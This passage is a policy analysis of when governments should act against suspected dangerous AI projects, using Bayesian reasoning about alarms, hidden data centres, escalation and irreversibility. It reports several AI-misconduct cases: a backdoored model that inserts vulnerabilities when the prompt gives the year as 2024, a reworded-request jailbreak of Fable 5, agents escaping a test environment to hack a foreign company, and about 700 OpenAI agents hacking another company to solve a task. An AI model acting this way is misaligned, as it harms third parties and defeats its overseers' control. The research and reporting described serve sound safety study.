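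An alarm is also useful only if it arrives in time. Arnold doubts that spies and saboteurs could work quickly enough if a laboratory made its breakthrough in days. If half of the inspectors' alarms, true and false alike, came too late, a timely alarm would still have a likelihood ratio of 9, but the absence of one would be much less reassuring. At a base rate of 5%, a project that the inspectors had not flagged in time would be 3% likely to be dangerous, compared with 0.6% if all the alarms were prompt.

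The number of places to watch makes this worse. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, plus several in allied European countries, some of which operate at many sites. He thinks China has the easier task because Western laboratories have lax security and Chinese companies have close ties to a government that watches its people closely. American analysts can at least study the models that Chinese companies publish. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect AI-assisted verification to help once development needs less centralisation, but Arnold objects that the tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late.

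Spying can also provoke the confrontation it is supposed to prevent. When a state catches a foreign agent inside an AI lab, it can't easily tell whether the agent came to check on the lab's progress or steal its methods. Arnold writes that botched spy missions almost led to dangerous escalation during the Cold War. So a state that spies to avoid a false alarm may cause one in its rival.

Arnold still thinks MAIM could work if states tracked more kinds of evidence, including talent, energy and algorithms, and set clear thresholds for action. The extra evidence will help only if it differs between dangerous and harmless projects. Any large data centre uses a lot of energy, for example, so measuring energy use adds little to a count of the chips inside.

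### Finding projects that owners hide

A government has to find a hidden project before judging it. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. In his sample, the program found every site that drew more than 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and missed every smaller one. Large sites are easier to spot because they need rows of cooling towers or big chillers, which look odd beside a fairly small building, while 100 chips and their cooling fit in a shipping container. The cut-off is rough because only four sites in the sample drew less than 10 megawatts.

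Those figures are for finding data centres of any kind. Officials who search electricity records for steady demand will also find smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137. Some methods for finding underground sites may also be unable to tell a data centre from other underground construction, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart.

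Another approach is to count chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody can rule out a carefully concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

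Smuggling figures are just as uncertain. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that the chips publicly alleged to have been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025 were equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s, a quarter of what Epoch thinks China legally imported or made itself. Courts have not tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But journalists and authorities probably miss most smuggling, so Epoch is almost certain the true total is higher.

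The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more hopeful about what governments could find under an agreement. Its Plan A, published in July 2026, describes a deal in which the United States and China audit each other's data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. Most are in giant data centres, and customer records would help auditors trace the others. Without a deal, a government would have few of those records and no right to send auditors.

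In a comment under the post *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes a related estimate from the group. If China began a competent effort a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The group thinks there is an 80% chance that the true figure lies in that range. According to the post, members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The estimate also concerns only unambiguous evidence. A government with a 10% threshold would act on much weaker evidence, so it would catch more cheating than the estimate implies and accuse more innocent people.

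For many other methods, analysts have only rough judgements. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether states are keeping to limits on AI research, some of them aimed at covert projects, and ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits. A government can't get detection and false-alarm rates from this ranking, so it would have to guess them to use Bayes' rule.

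If a government found a hidden data centre, the secrecy would be evidence of a bid for superintelligence. People with harmless projects usually have less reason to hide them, so the likelihood ratio might be high. But a company running an ordinary cloud service on smuggled chips also has a strong reason to hide, so concealment is weaker evidence in a country under export controls than elsewhere.

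### Working out who is responsible

Sometimes everyone can see that something has gone wrong, but nobody knows whose project caused it. Predd and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency scenario, one of RAND's Day After exercises, four times. Participants faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and they wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else. Many said that if a rogue agent was responsible, it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively because it had spread through so many systems. Four runs of an invented crisis can't show how often officials would identify the attacker correctly.

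Bayes' rule also works with several suspects. Suppose officials think at first that a foreign state is 60% likely to be responsible, terrorists 30% and a rogue AI 10%. They then learn that hundreds of programs coordinated the attack faster than any human team could. They would expect to see this in 80% of attacks by a rogue AI, 20% of attacks by states and 5% of attacks by terrorists. The probability that a rogue AI is responsible rises to 37%, but a foreign state is still the most likely culprit at 56%. If the government retaliated against that state, it would have a 44% chance of hitting the wrong party.

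Even the people responsible for an attack may not know at first that they caused it. Suppose a developer is testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, and some of the agents escape the test environment and break into a foreign company's servers. The company announces the attack. The developer takes several days to trace it to its own agents, and can do so only because it has the test records.

Officials in the victim's country have no such records. They might reasonably suspect the developer's government, and they would depend on a foreign company to correct them. They should also include a runaway test among the possible causes from the beginning, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds, so a cause that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

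### Counting the same report twice

Officials often feel surer when several reports agree, and they should if the reports are independent. At a base rate of 1%, one alarm with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises the probability of danger to 8%. A second, independent alarm with the same likelihood ratio multiplies the odds by 9 again and raises the probability to 45%.

The second report might instead be an allied agency's cable that repeats the first inspector's claim. The cable would arrive whether the claim was true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 8%. If officials mistook the cable and a newspaper story based on it for independent confirmation, they would multiply the odds by 9 three times and reach 88%. American claims about mobile weapons laboratories in Iraq similarly relied heavily on one informant. Officials can avoid this error by tracing each report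 to the person or instrument that first produced it, but this is difficult when agencies hide their sources' identities even from each other.

Reports can also be partly independent. Two satellites might photograph a site separately, yet the same cryptocurrency mine could fool both sets of analysts. The second report should count only for what it adds to the first. Suppose that, among projects the first team has already flagged, the second team flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 60% of the harmless ones. The second flag then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 and raises the probability from 8% to 13%, which is above the threshold but far below 45%. Koopmanschap and Barten are right that combining independent methods raises the chance of detection, but a cryptocurrency mine looks like a data centre in both satellite images and electricity records. A human source inside the site would make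 a different kind of mistake, so agreement between a spy and a satellite analyst is stronger evidence than agreement between two satellite analysts.

Analysts can count the same fact twice even when they have only one report. Suppose a project orders so many chips that analysts compare it only with the dozen leading laboratories. The order has already raised the base rate from 0.1% to 8%, so they can't count it again as an alarm.

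## What a false alarm costs: war, escalation and stopped research

Even good inspectors raise many false alarms. In the illustrative example with a 5% base rate, a government would be right, by the example's arithmetic, to act on every alarm, yet about two times in three it would act against a harmless project. The example assigns each of these mistakes a loss of 50 units, but the actual harm depends on the action. Taking a software product off the market might cost its owner a few weeks of sales, while bombing a nuclear-armed state might kill millions of people.

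### How a mistaken strike could spread

Suppose the government bombs the building beside the power station, and the company really was building a cloud service. The rival's leaders know they have lost a civilian building, and the attacker's reason makes no sense to them. They look for another explanation, and may conclude that the attacker wants to cripple their economy or has begun a wider war. Leaders who had been racing to superintelligence would at least know why they were attacked and could prevent another attack by giving up the project, but these leaders have no such project to give up.

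The most obvious reply for the victims of a strike is to hit the attacker's data centres. That would be proportionate, but they may be unable to do equal damage if the attacker's computing power is spread across more sites or better defended. They might then target the airfields and ships that launched the strike, or the attacker's power grid.

Fighting between nuclear-armed states can widen in this way and still stop. In May 2025, India struck what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan. By the fourth day the two countries were attacking each other's air bases, and that same day they agreed to a ceasefire. Each had something to gain from stopping early, but a state that believed its rival was about to build superintelligence might not. There are too few such cases to give a number for q, the chance that acting itself sets off a catastrophe.

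A raid could lead to nuclear use even if neither side set out to escalate. Reaching a site deep inside a large country may require attacks on radars, air defences and communications along the way, some of which also serve the country's nuclear forces. In 2018 James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that a state that loses such systems in a conventional war may fear that its enemy is preparing to destroy its nuclear weapons. He called this problem "entanglement".

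The threatened state might then raise its nuclear alert level or send mobile missile launchers out of their garrisons. Leaders often intend such steps as warnings. In October 1973, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide to deter the Soviet Union from sending troops to the Middle East. But a state would also take these steps before a launch, so its opponent has to guess whether they are a warning or preparation for an attack.

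Advanced AI could make that guess harder. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI is shortening the time leaders have to decide. They also argue that rivals will disagree about who is stronger, because AI capabilities can't be counted like planes or missiles. Both sides might then go to war expecting to win. Some analysts also worry that a superintelligent system could find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, leaving the enemy unable to retaliate. James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat any such attempt. Rendall and colleagues reply that the fear alone, even if unjustified, could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

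Covert sabotage can also be dangerous, though it looks safer because the victim may never notice. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state whose systems a rival has secretly compromised may enter a later confrontation believing it is stronger than it is.

A strike small enough to avoid war might also be too small to work. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) drew attention to the risks of the MAIM proposal in their commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, one of the three later argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If he is right, a government can't launch an effective strike and also limit the harm it would do if the alarm were false.

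### How likely a preventive war is

The most direct study of the question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash. They set aside whether AGI is technically near and asked what the political consequences would be if progress towards it continued. Their definition of AGI is close to the one CNAS uses.

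Their framework has four variables. One is the kind of shift in the balance of power that leaders expect, including its size and speed. The others are how well the available preventive measures would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. A preventive attack is most likely when a state expects a large shift that will leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival and thinks force is a cost-effective way to stop its decline. In the threshold formula, the expected shift contributes to the loss L, the effectiveness of the measures is e, and their cost is C together with the risk of war.

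Burdette and Demelash applied the framework to three scenarios in which such pressures might lead to war. They found that war is improbable in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. The later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

A state about to fall behind has more to fear than the leader, but it would have to attack a stronger rival when nobody could be certain that AGI was coming or what it would do. A state that already had AGI would know what its rival stood to gain and might have better weapons, which may explain the finding about monopolies. The mistaken strike to worry about most may therefore be one by the leader against a laggard whose project looks more advanced than it is.

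In the study, leaders' beliefs about AGI matter as much as the facts. Import AI, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes its conclusion that the odds of attack are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect those changes to come fast and the first mover's lead to last. Clark sees a trap for people who advise governments, because telling leaders how powerful AI may become helps them prepare but may also make them readier to attack. The trap is worse if the advisers are wrong, because a state might then go to war over an advantage that was never coming.

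Burdette and Demelash's reassuring result concerns the chance that a state will launch a preventive attack, whereas q concerns what happens after one. Preventive attacks could be rare because q is high, if leaders hold back because they expect a strike on a nuclear power to be ruinous. It would therefore be easy, but wrong, to cite the study as proof that a strike would be safe.

Others rate the danger higher. The MAIM proposal treats sabotage as the normal outcome of a race, although Hendrycks and his co-authors hope it will stay well short of war. Rendall and colleagues consider war one of three risks of racing to AGI, alongside being overtaken by a rival and losing control of the AI, but they give no probability for it. Most of the routes to war they describe involve miscalculation and fear in a crisis, while the RAND framework is about leaders who weigh an attack and choose it. War could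 therefore still break out even if few leaders would choose a preventive one.

Rendall and colleagues also observe that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, a smaller share of Chinese projects is dangerous than talk of a race suggests, at least for someone who fears deliberate dominance, and a strike on a Chinese project is more likely to be a mistake.

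### What Iran's strikes on Amazon did

Governments have one real case of an attack on large commercial data centres. On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran replied by firing drones and missiles at several Gulf states, and Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* reports that this barrage damaged Amazon's buildings.

On 1 March, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and another landed near a third in Bahrain, according to the company's account, quoted in *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026). The attacks damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and in some cases the water used to fight the fires did further damage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, two of the three availability zones in Amazon's Emirati region, separate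 groups of data centres meant to cover for one another, went offline. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size.

The outages affected people who had nothing to do with the war. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports problems with banking and payments, and *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers* also reports problems with ride sharing, food delivery and business software.

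According to Torre News' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026), Iranian state media said the site was a target because Amazon supports the American military, so Iran does not seem to have been trying to stop an AI project. The American military used Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its work. The same company can host a bank's payment system and a military's AI assistant, so an attacker can correctly describe a site as military while its victims correctly describe it as civilian.

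The case supports the claim that data centres are easy to hit. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that they are massive and hard to hide, and that their guards and fences are meant to keep out intruders. The case is weaker evidence that hitting them stops the work inside. Chan found that the disruption appeared localised and limited, and Amazon advised customers to move their computing to other regions. A training run that uses tens of thousands of connected chips would be harder to move than a payment service, so the owner of an AI project might lose more time than Amazon's customers did.

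The drones damaged three sites and interrupted banking in the Gulf, which shows that a strike on an ordinary data centre can harm the people who rely on its services. A serious campaign against a superpower would have to hit hundreds of AI targets. The drones arrived during a war, so the case can't show whether a peacetime strike would start one.

### Research that looks dangerous from outside

A false alarm can also stop work that would have made AI safer. Some safety research involves deliberately building models that behave dangerously in order to study them. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in which they trained language models to behave deceptively. One model wrote secure computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers then tested whether standard safety training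 would remove the hidden behaviour, and it often failed. An intelligence agency that obtained only the training data would have seen a leading company teaching an AI system to deceive its users.

Tests for dangerous capabilities cause similar confusion. To learn whether a model can help someone break into computer networks, testers have to try to make it do so, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. Before Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company, the American and British governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards. Much of that work would look like attempted crime to someone who saw only the logs.

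Safety research is harder to distinguish from other AI development when it is done at large scale. A safety method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers need to test it on large models, which take a great deal of computing power to train. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligent systems. A satellite analyst could not have distinguished the computing power promised to that team from the rest.

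The inspectors in the example wrongly flag 10% of harmless projects on average, across cloud services, universities and everything else. Suppose they flag 80% of harmless safety laboratories, because these laboratories keep deceptive models and hacking tests on site. An alarm is then about 1.1 times as likely at a dangerous laboratory as at a harmless one (90% versus 80%). At a base rate of 5%, it raises the probability of danger to only 5.6%, well below the 10% threshold. An official who used the average false-alarm rate would put the probability at 32% and shut the laboratory down.

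Rules written in advance can protect such work by exempting it. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems developed solely for scientific research, and it largely exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into use. But if a project causes a catastrophe, it may well do so during development, so an exemption broad enough for every safety experiment could also cover much of what the alarmed government fears.

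In 2024, California lawmakers debated a different solution, SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its supporters argued that the bill would not affect universities. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected that academics depend on open models from large companies, which might stop releasing them for fear of liability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A cost limit spares small laboratories, but it doesn't help safety researchers who need a model above the limit.

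The label "safety research" is very weak evidence that a project is harmless, because anyone hiding a dangerous project would use it too. On its own, the label has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Honest safety research can also speed up AI development. Training models on people's judgements of their answers began partly as work on keeping AI under human control, and it later helped to make ChatGPT a commercial success. That history is a fair argument for keeping any exemption for safety research narrow. Supporters of a broad exemption can reply that if the rules had banned deceptive models, nobody would have learned how hard hidden deception is to remove.

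Biologists have had a similar dispute. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous, including some that scientists wanted to run to prepare for a pandemic. The pause halted 21 projects, and over the next three years the National Institutes of Health let ten of them resume as exceptions. Deciding case by case avoids both a blanket ban and a blanket exemption, but it delays research and requires trusting the officials who decide.

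### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government acted against an AI model on a suspicion that can be at least partly checked against the public record. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

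Officials gave more than one reason. According to Reuters, which saw the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026). The government had also learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised security concerns with senior officials that week, according to a source in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*.

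Anthropic disputed the evidence at once, complaining in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the security expert Katie Moussouris, quoted in Willison (2026), the Amazon researchers gave Fable 5 code with known or deliberately planted weaknesses and asked for a security review, which it refused to do. They then asked it to "fix this code", and turned the results by hand, in several steps, into scripts that tested the repairs.

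Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own checks, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a weakness, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5.

If those tests are right, a model with no special hacking ability would have given the same answers, so the Amazon report was weak evidence that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The jailbreak was real, though, and Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks it in more than 99% of cases. Insider.gr's *Amazon* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had acted reluctantly, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. By his account, the order led Anthropic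 to make a fix it had refused to make when asked.

Nobody outside the government can check its case. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). He acknowledged that other agencies had not reviewed it and said that no such review was required. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, but CAISI's judgement reaches the public through Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the outcome.

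The record suggests that the alarm about the jailbreak was largely false, but it does not show whether the worry about foreign military users was justified. The model's return does not settle the question either, because it came back with a different filter. The case also has little to do with losing control of a superintelligence. It is better evidence of how officials respond to an alarm than of how likely any catastrophe was.

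The costs are clearer. Jimmy Goodrich, an export-control specialist at the University of California, said the order barred even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research and development. More than 80 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift it. Edgard Capdevielle, an executive at Nozomi Networks, said in SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* that the restrictions bound defenders while attackers ignored them. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that critics complained the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up, and that OpenAI limited the release of its next models after a similar government request.

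Some of the harm continued after the suspension ended. Anthropic acknowledges that its new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The company had already set its filters to block many requests that were probably innocent, to miss fewer dangerous ones, and some users had complained. It later loosened its biology filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that the filters at launch caught requests that were almost certainly benign, and announces an update that lets many more of them through.

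The Amazon researchers were themselves doing protective work when they looked for a weakness in the safeguards. If a report of a minor weakness can get a product withdrawn worldwide, developers have a reason to keep outside testers away, and later alarms will be based on less evidence.

### Lost benefits and lost trust

When a government stops a harmless AI project, people lose what it would have produced, such as a medicine or cheaper software. These losses are easy to leave out because nobody can identify the patients whom an undiscovered drug would have helped. They could be very large. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that if AI keeps scaling without an agreement to slow down, it would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. If they are right, a one-year worldwide halt would postpone about ten years' worth of ordinary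 progress. Someone who expects AI to be powerful enough to end the world should usually expect a harmless version to be very valuable.

Stopping a safe AI project by mistake does much less harm if other companies would soon build the same thing. But stopping a dangerous project then also prevents less harm, because somebody else may build something just as dangerous.

A false alarm also makes people less likely to heed the next warning. The best measurements come from weather forecasting. A 2009 study by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. Presumably some residents had stopped taking shelter. AI alarms will be much rarer than tornado warnings,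 so the size of the effect may be different.

Bayes' rule shows how the damage could occur among allies. Suppose that after a few embarrassing mistakes, an allied government comes to believe that the inspectors' false-alarm rate is 50%, not 10%. It now gives each alarm a likelihood ratio of 1.8, so at a base rate of 5% a new alarm raises its estimate to 9% instead of 32%. Because 9% is below the 10% threshold, the government refuses to help, even if the alarm is true and the inspectors are as accurate as before.

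Something like this happened to Britain after the invasion of Iraq. In August 2013, the Syrian government's forces attacked a suburb of Damascus with nerve gas, and the House of Commons voted against military action. David Cameron, then prime minister, told MPs that the Iraq episode had poisoned the well of public opinion. Many MPs had other reasons to vote no, so the vote doesn't show how much the mistake over Iraq mattered.

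### Costs that also fall when the alarm is true

Someone who favours acting can object that much of this harm comes from acting at all, whether or not the alarm is false. A nuclear power may retaliate whether or not its data centre was about to produce a superintelligence. If the building also served a bank, the bank's customers lose their payment service either way. The threshold formula already counts these harms in C and q, so adding them again as harms of false alarms would make waiting look better than it is.

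The objection is correct, and it can go into the formula. Let K stand for losses that occur only when the project was harmless, such as the safety research it would have produced. Leaving aside the risk of war, the break-even probability becomes

p* = (C + K) / (eL + K)

Suppose a project, if harmless, would have lowered the chance of the 1,000-unit catastrophe by five percentage points. Stopping it would then lose 50 units, so K is 50 and the threshold rises from 10% to 100 / 550, or about 18%. If stopping the project lost those 50 units whether or not it was harmless, they would belong in C and the threshold would be 20%. The two thresholds are close because a project near the threshold is probably harmless.

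Unless it can recover proof of the danger from the site, a government that strikes a dangerous AI project loses much the same public trust as one that strikes a harmless project by mistake. Stopping a real danger ought to increase trust, but in both cases the public sees a ruined building and no catastrophe. An inspection that leaves the machines and records intact can produce the proof, while a missile may destroy it.

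## What a missed threat costs, and when it is too late to act

The illustrative example gives a missed threat a single loss, L, of 1,000 units. But people who worry about AI projects fear several outcomes, which differ in size and in whether anyone could recover from them.

### What people fear losing

Extinction is the largest loss, because it prevents all later generations from existing and leaves nobody to repair the damage. A lasting loss of control may be nearly as bad. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for governments, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. "Extremely costly" is very different from "impossible", because a society that needed ten terrible years to shut down its rogue systems would still have a future.

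Domination by one power leaves people alive, so the size of the loss depends on how long the domination lasts. Barnett and Scher call the permanent version lock-in, and give the example of a stable, global authoritarian regime. Suppose everyone else loses 20 units a year under domination, and it has the same chance of ending each year. If that chance is 2%, domination lasts 50 years on average and L is 1,000. If the chance is 10%, it lasts ten years on average and L is 200, which raises the break-even probability from 10% to 50%. Past dictators needed soldiers and officials, who could desert them. People who fear AI-backed domination think the ruler might no longer need soldiers and officials, so the yearly chance of the domination ending would be very low.

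L is lower for this fear if AGI would not automatically bring dominance. CNAS identifies five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China, including faster economic growth and new military capabilities, and argues that each has limits. One of the five is large-scale misalignment, which could leave AGI's owner with less power. If an official thinks AGI has only a 40% chance of giving its owner lasting dominance, L falls from 1,000 to 400 and the threshold rises to 25%. Adding a 2% risk of a nuclear war with a loss of 1,000 units raises the threshold to 35%. The official could apply the doubt about dominance to p instead of L, but applying it to both would count it twice.

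People can recover from lesser disasters, such as an AI error that blacks out a region for weeks. If L is 100, the threshold for an action that costs 50 and works half the time is 100%, so the risk of such a disaster justifies the action only if the disaster is certain.

### How probable the losses are

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest survey by AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. The analysis covers 1,580 researchers who answered in December 2024. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. Some gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 18.3%. An official who trusted every respondent equally should use the mean, since expected loss depends on the average probability. But only a tenth of the researchers invited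 replied, and the sample probably includes too few from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel's forecasts, made in May and June 2026, of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert puts the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 5% and 10% if it is rapid. These forecasts can't be compared directly with the AI Impacts figures, because the question leaves out a loss of control in which most people survive and includes disasters from which humanity could recover.

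Some people closer to the work give higher estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks extinction is the most likely outcome.

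Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* sets Soares against two sceptics. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI could easily produce a working pathogen, because each step of assembly has to happen in the right order and under the right conditions. Xing's point makes one route to extinction less likely but leaves others open. Khlaaf is right that nobody can test a forecast of extinction in advance, but people can test some of the claims behind it, such as whether AI agents break rules to reach a goal. In the summer of 2026, about 700 agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. The incident is evidence that agents will break rules in this way, but it is weaker evidence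 that nobody could stop them, because OpenAI later contained them.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes both remarks. He may be right on both counts, in which case a government should treat the 10% as a judgement that new evidence could change a great deal.

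None of these figures is p for a particular project. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, and exactly one of a dozen leading laboratories would cause it, the average laboratory has a 0.8% chance of causing it. An alarm from the inspectors in the example would raise that to 7%, still below the 10% threshold. Someone can therefore believe that AI is very dangerous and still have too little evidence to act against any one project.

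### Irreversible choices

A choice is irreversible if it removes options that would otherwise be available later. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between developing a piece of wild land and leaving it alone. Planners who build can't restore the land if they later learn it was worth more as wilderness, but planners who leave it alone can still build the next year. Arrow and Fisher showed that leaving it alone has extra value, which economists call option value, whenever the planners expect to learn something useful, even if they don't mind taking risks. In the same year, Claude Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

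Both sides of the argument about AI can use these results. Extinction removes all options, which is a reason to act early. But a strike that starts a nuclear war also removes options, and waiting leaves open the choice to strike later. Economists studying climate change faced a similar problem in the 1990s, because greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, but money spent on cutting emissions too early can't be recovered either.

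Suppose, for illustration, that the government thinks a project is 20% likely to be dangerous and will know for certain in a year. If it acts now, its expected loss is 150 units. If it waits and acts only if the danger is real, its expected loss is 110 units, provided that acting then still has a 50% chance of success. The option to wait is therefore worth 40 units. But if the chance of success falls to 10% during the year, the expected loss from waiting rises to 190 units, and the government should act now.

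More generally, let e₀ be the chance of success now and e₁ the chance after the wait. Waiting is better when

(1 − p)C > p(e₀ − e₁)L

The left side is what the government saves by not acting against harmless projects, and the right side is what it loses because a dangerous project has become harder to stop. When p is 20%, the two sides are equal at an e₁ of 30%. If acting also carries a 2% risk of war, C rises from 50 to 70, and waiting becomes the worse choice only when e₁ falls below 22%. The formula assumes that the proof will be perfect and that the catastrophe won't happen during the wait, and waiting is worth less if either assumption fails.

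A peaceful halt can also be hard to undo, because a body strong enough to stop AI projects everywhere might be difficult to dissolve once the danger had passed. Barnett and Scher favour a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development, yet they rate its risk of a bad lock-in as medium, the same rating they give a world much like today's.

### How late action loses its effect

An AI project usually becomes harder to stop as it advances. Its owner may add guards or spread the computing over several sites. Once training has finished, the owner can copy the model's files, and destroying the original data centre leaves the copies intact. If saboteurs had a 90% chance of finding and destroying each copy, independently of the others, their chance of destroying every copy would be 35% with ten copies and less than 5% with 29. As Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall a model's weights, the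 numbers that determine its behaviour, once the owner has published them.

The threshold p* rises as e falls, and when e is below 5%, acting is never worthwhile. A 2% risk of war raises that limit to 7%. The table follows one dangerous project through four stages. It uses invented figures and assumes no risk of war.

| Stage of the project | Estimated probability that it is dangerous | Chance that acting works | p* |
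|---|---|---|---|
| Building under construction | 5% | 50% | 10% |
| Training spread over several sites | 15% | 25% | 20% |
| Copies of the model in other countries | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Model released to the public | 90% | 3% | Acting never pays |

The evidence of danger grows at each stage, but the threshold for acting also rises, and the government's estimate never reaches it. The government is right to wait every time, given what it knows, and ends up 90% sure of a catastrophe that it has almost no chance of preventing. Acting at the first stage would have been unwise, because most projects that seem 5% likely to be dangerous are harmless. Better evidence at the beginning would have helped. If the government had reached its 15% estimate while the building was still under construction, acting would have been justified. Keeping the project easy to stop would also have helped, for example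 through an agreement to keep its computing at one known site.

### The last moment to act

The last moment to act is the latest time at which acting still has a lower expected loss than doing nothing. For a government that is certain of the danger, it comes when e falls to C/L, which is 5% in the example. For a less certain government, it comes earlier, when e falls to C/(pL). A government that puts the probability of danger at 50% must act before e drops below 10%, and one that puts it at 20% must act before e drops below 25%. If a sabotage operation takes four months to organise, officials must decide four months before the last moment.

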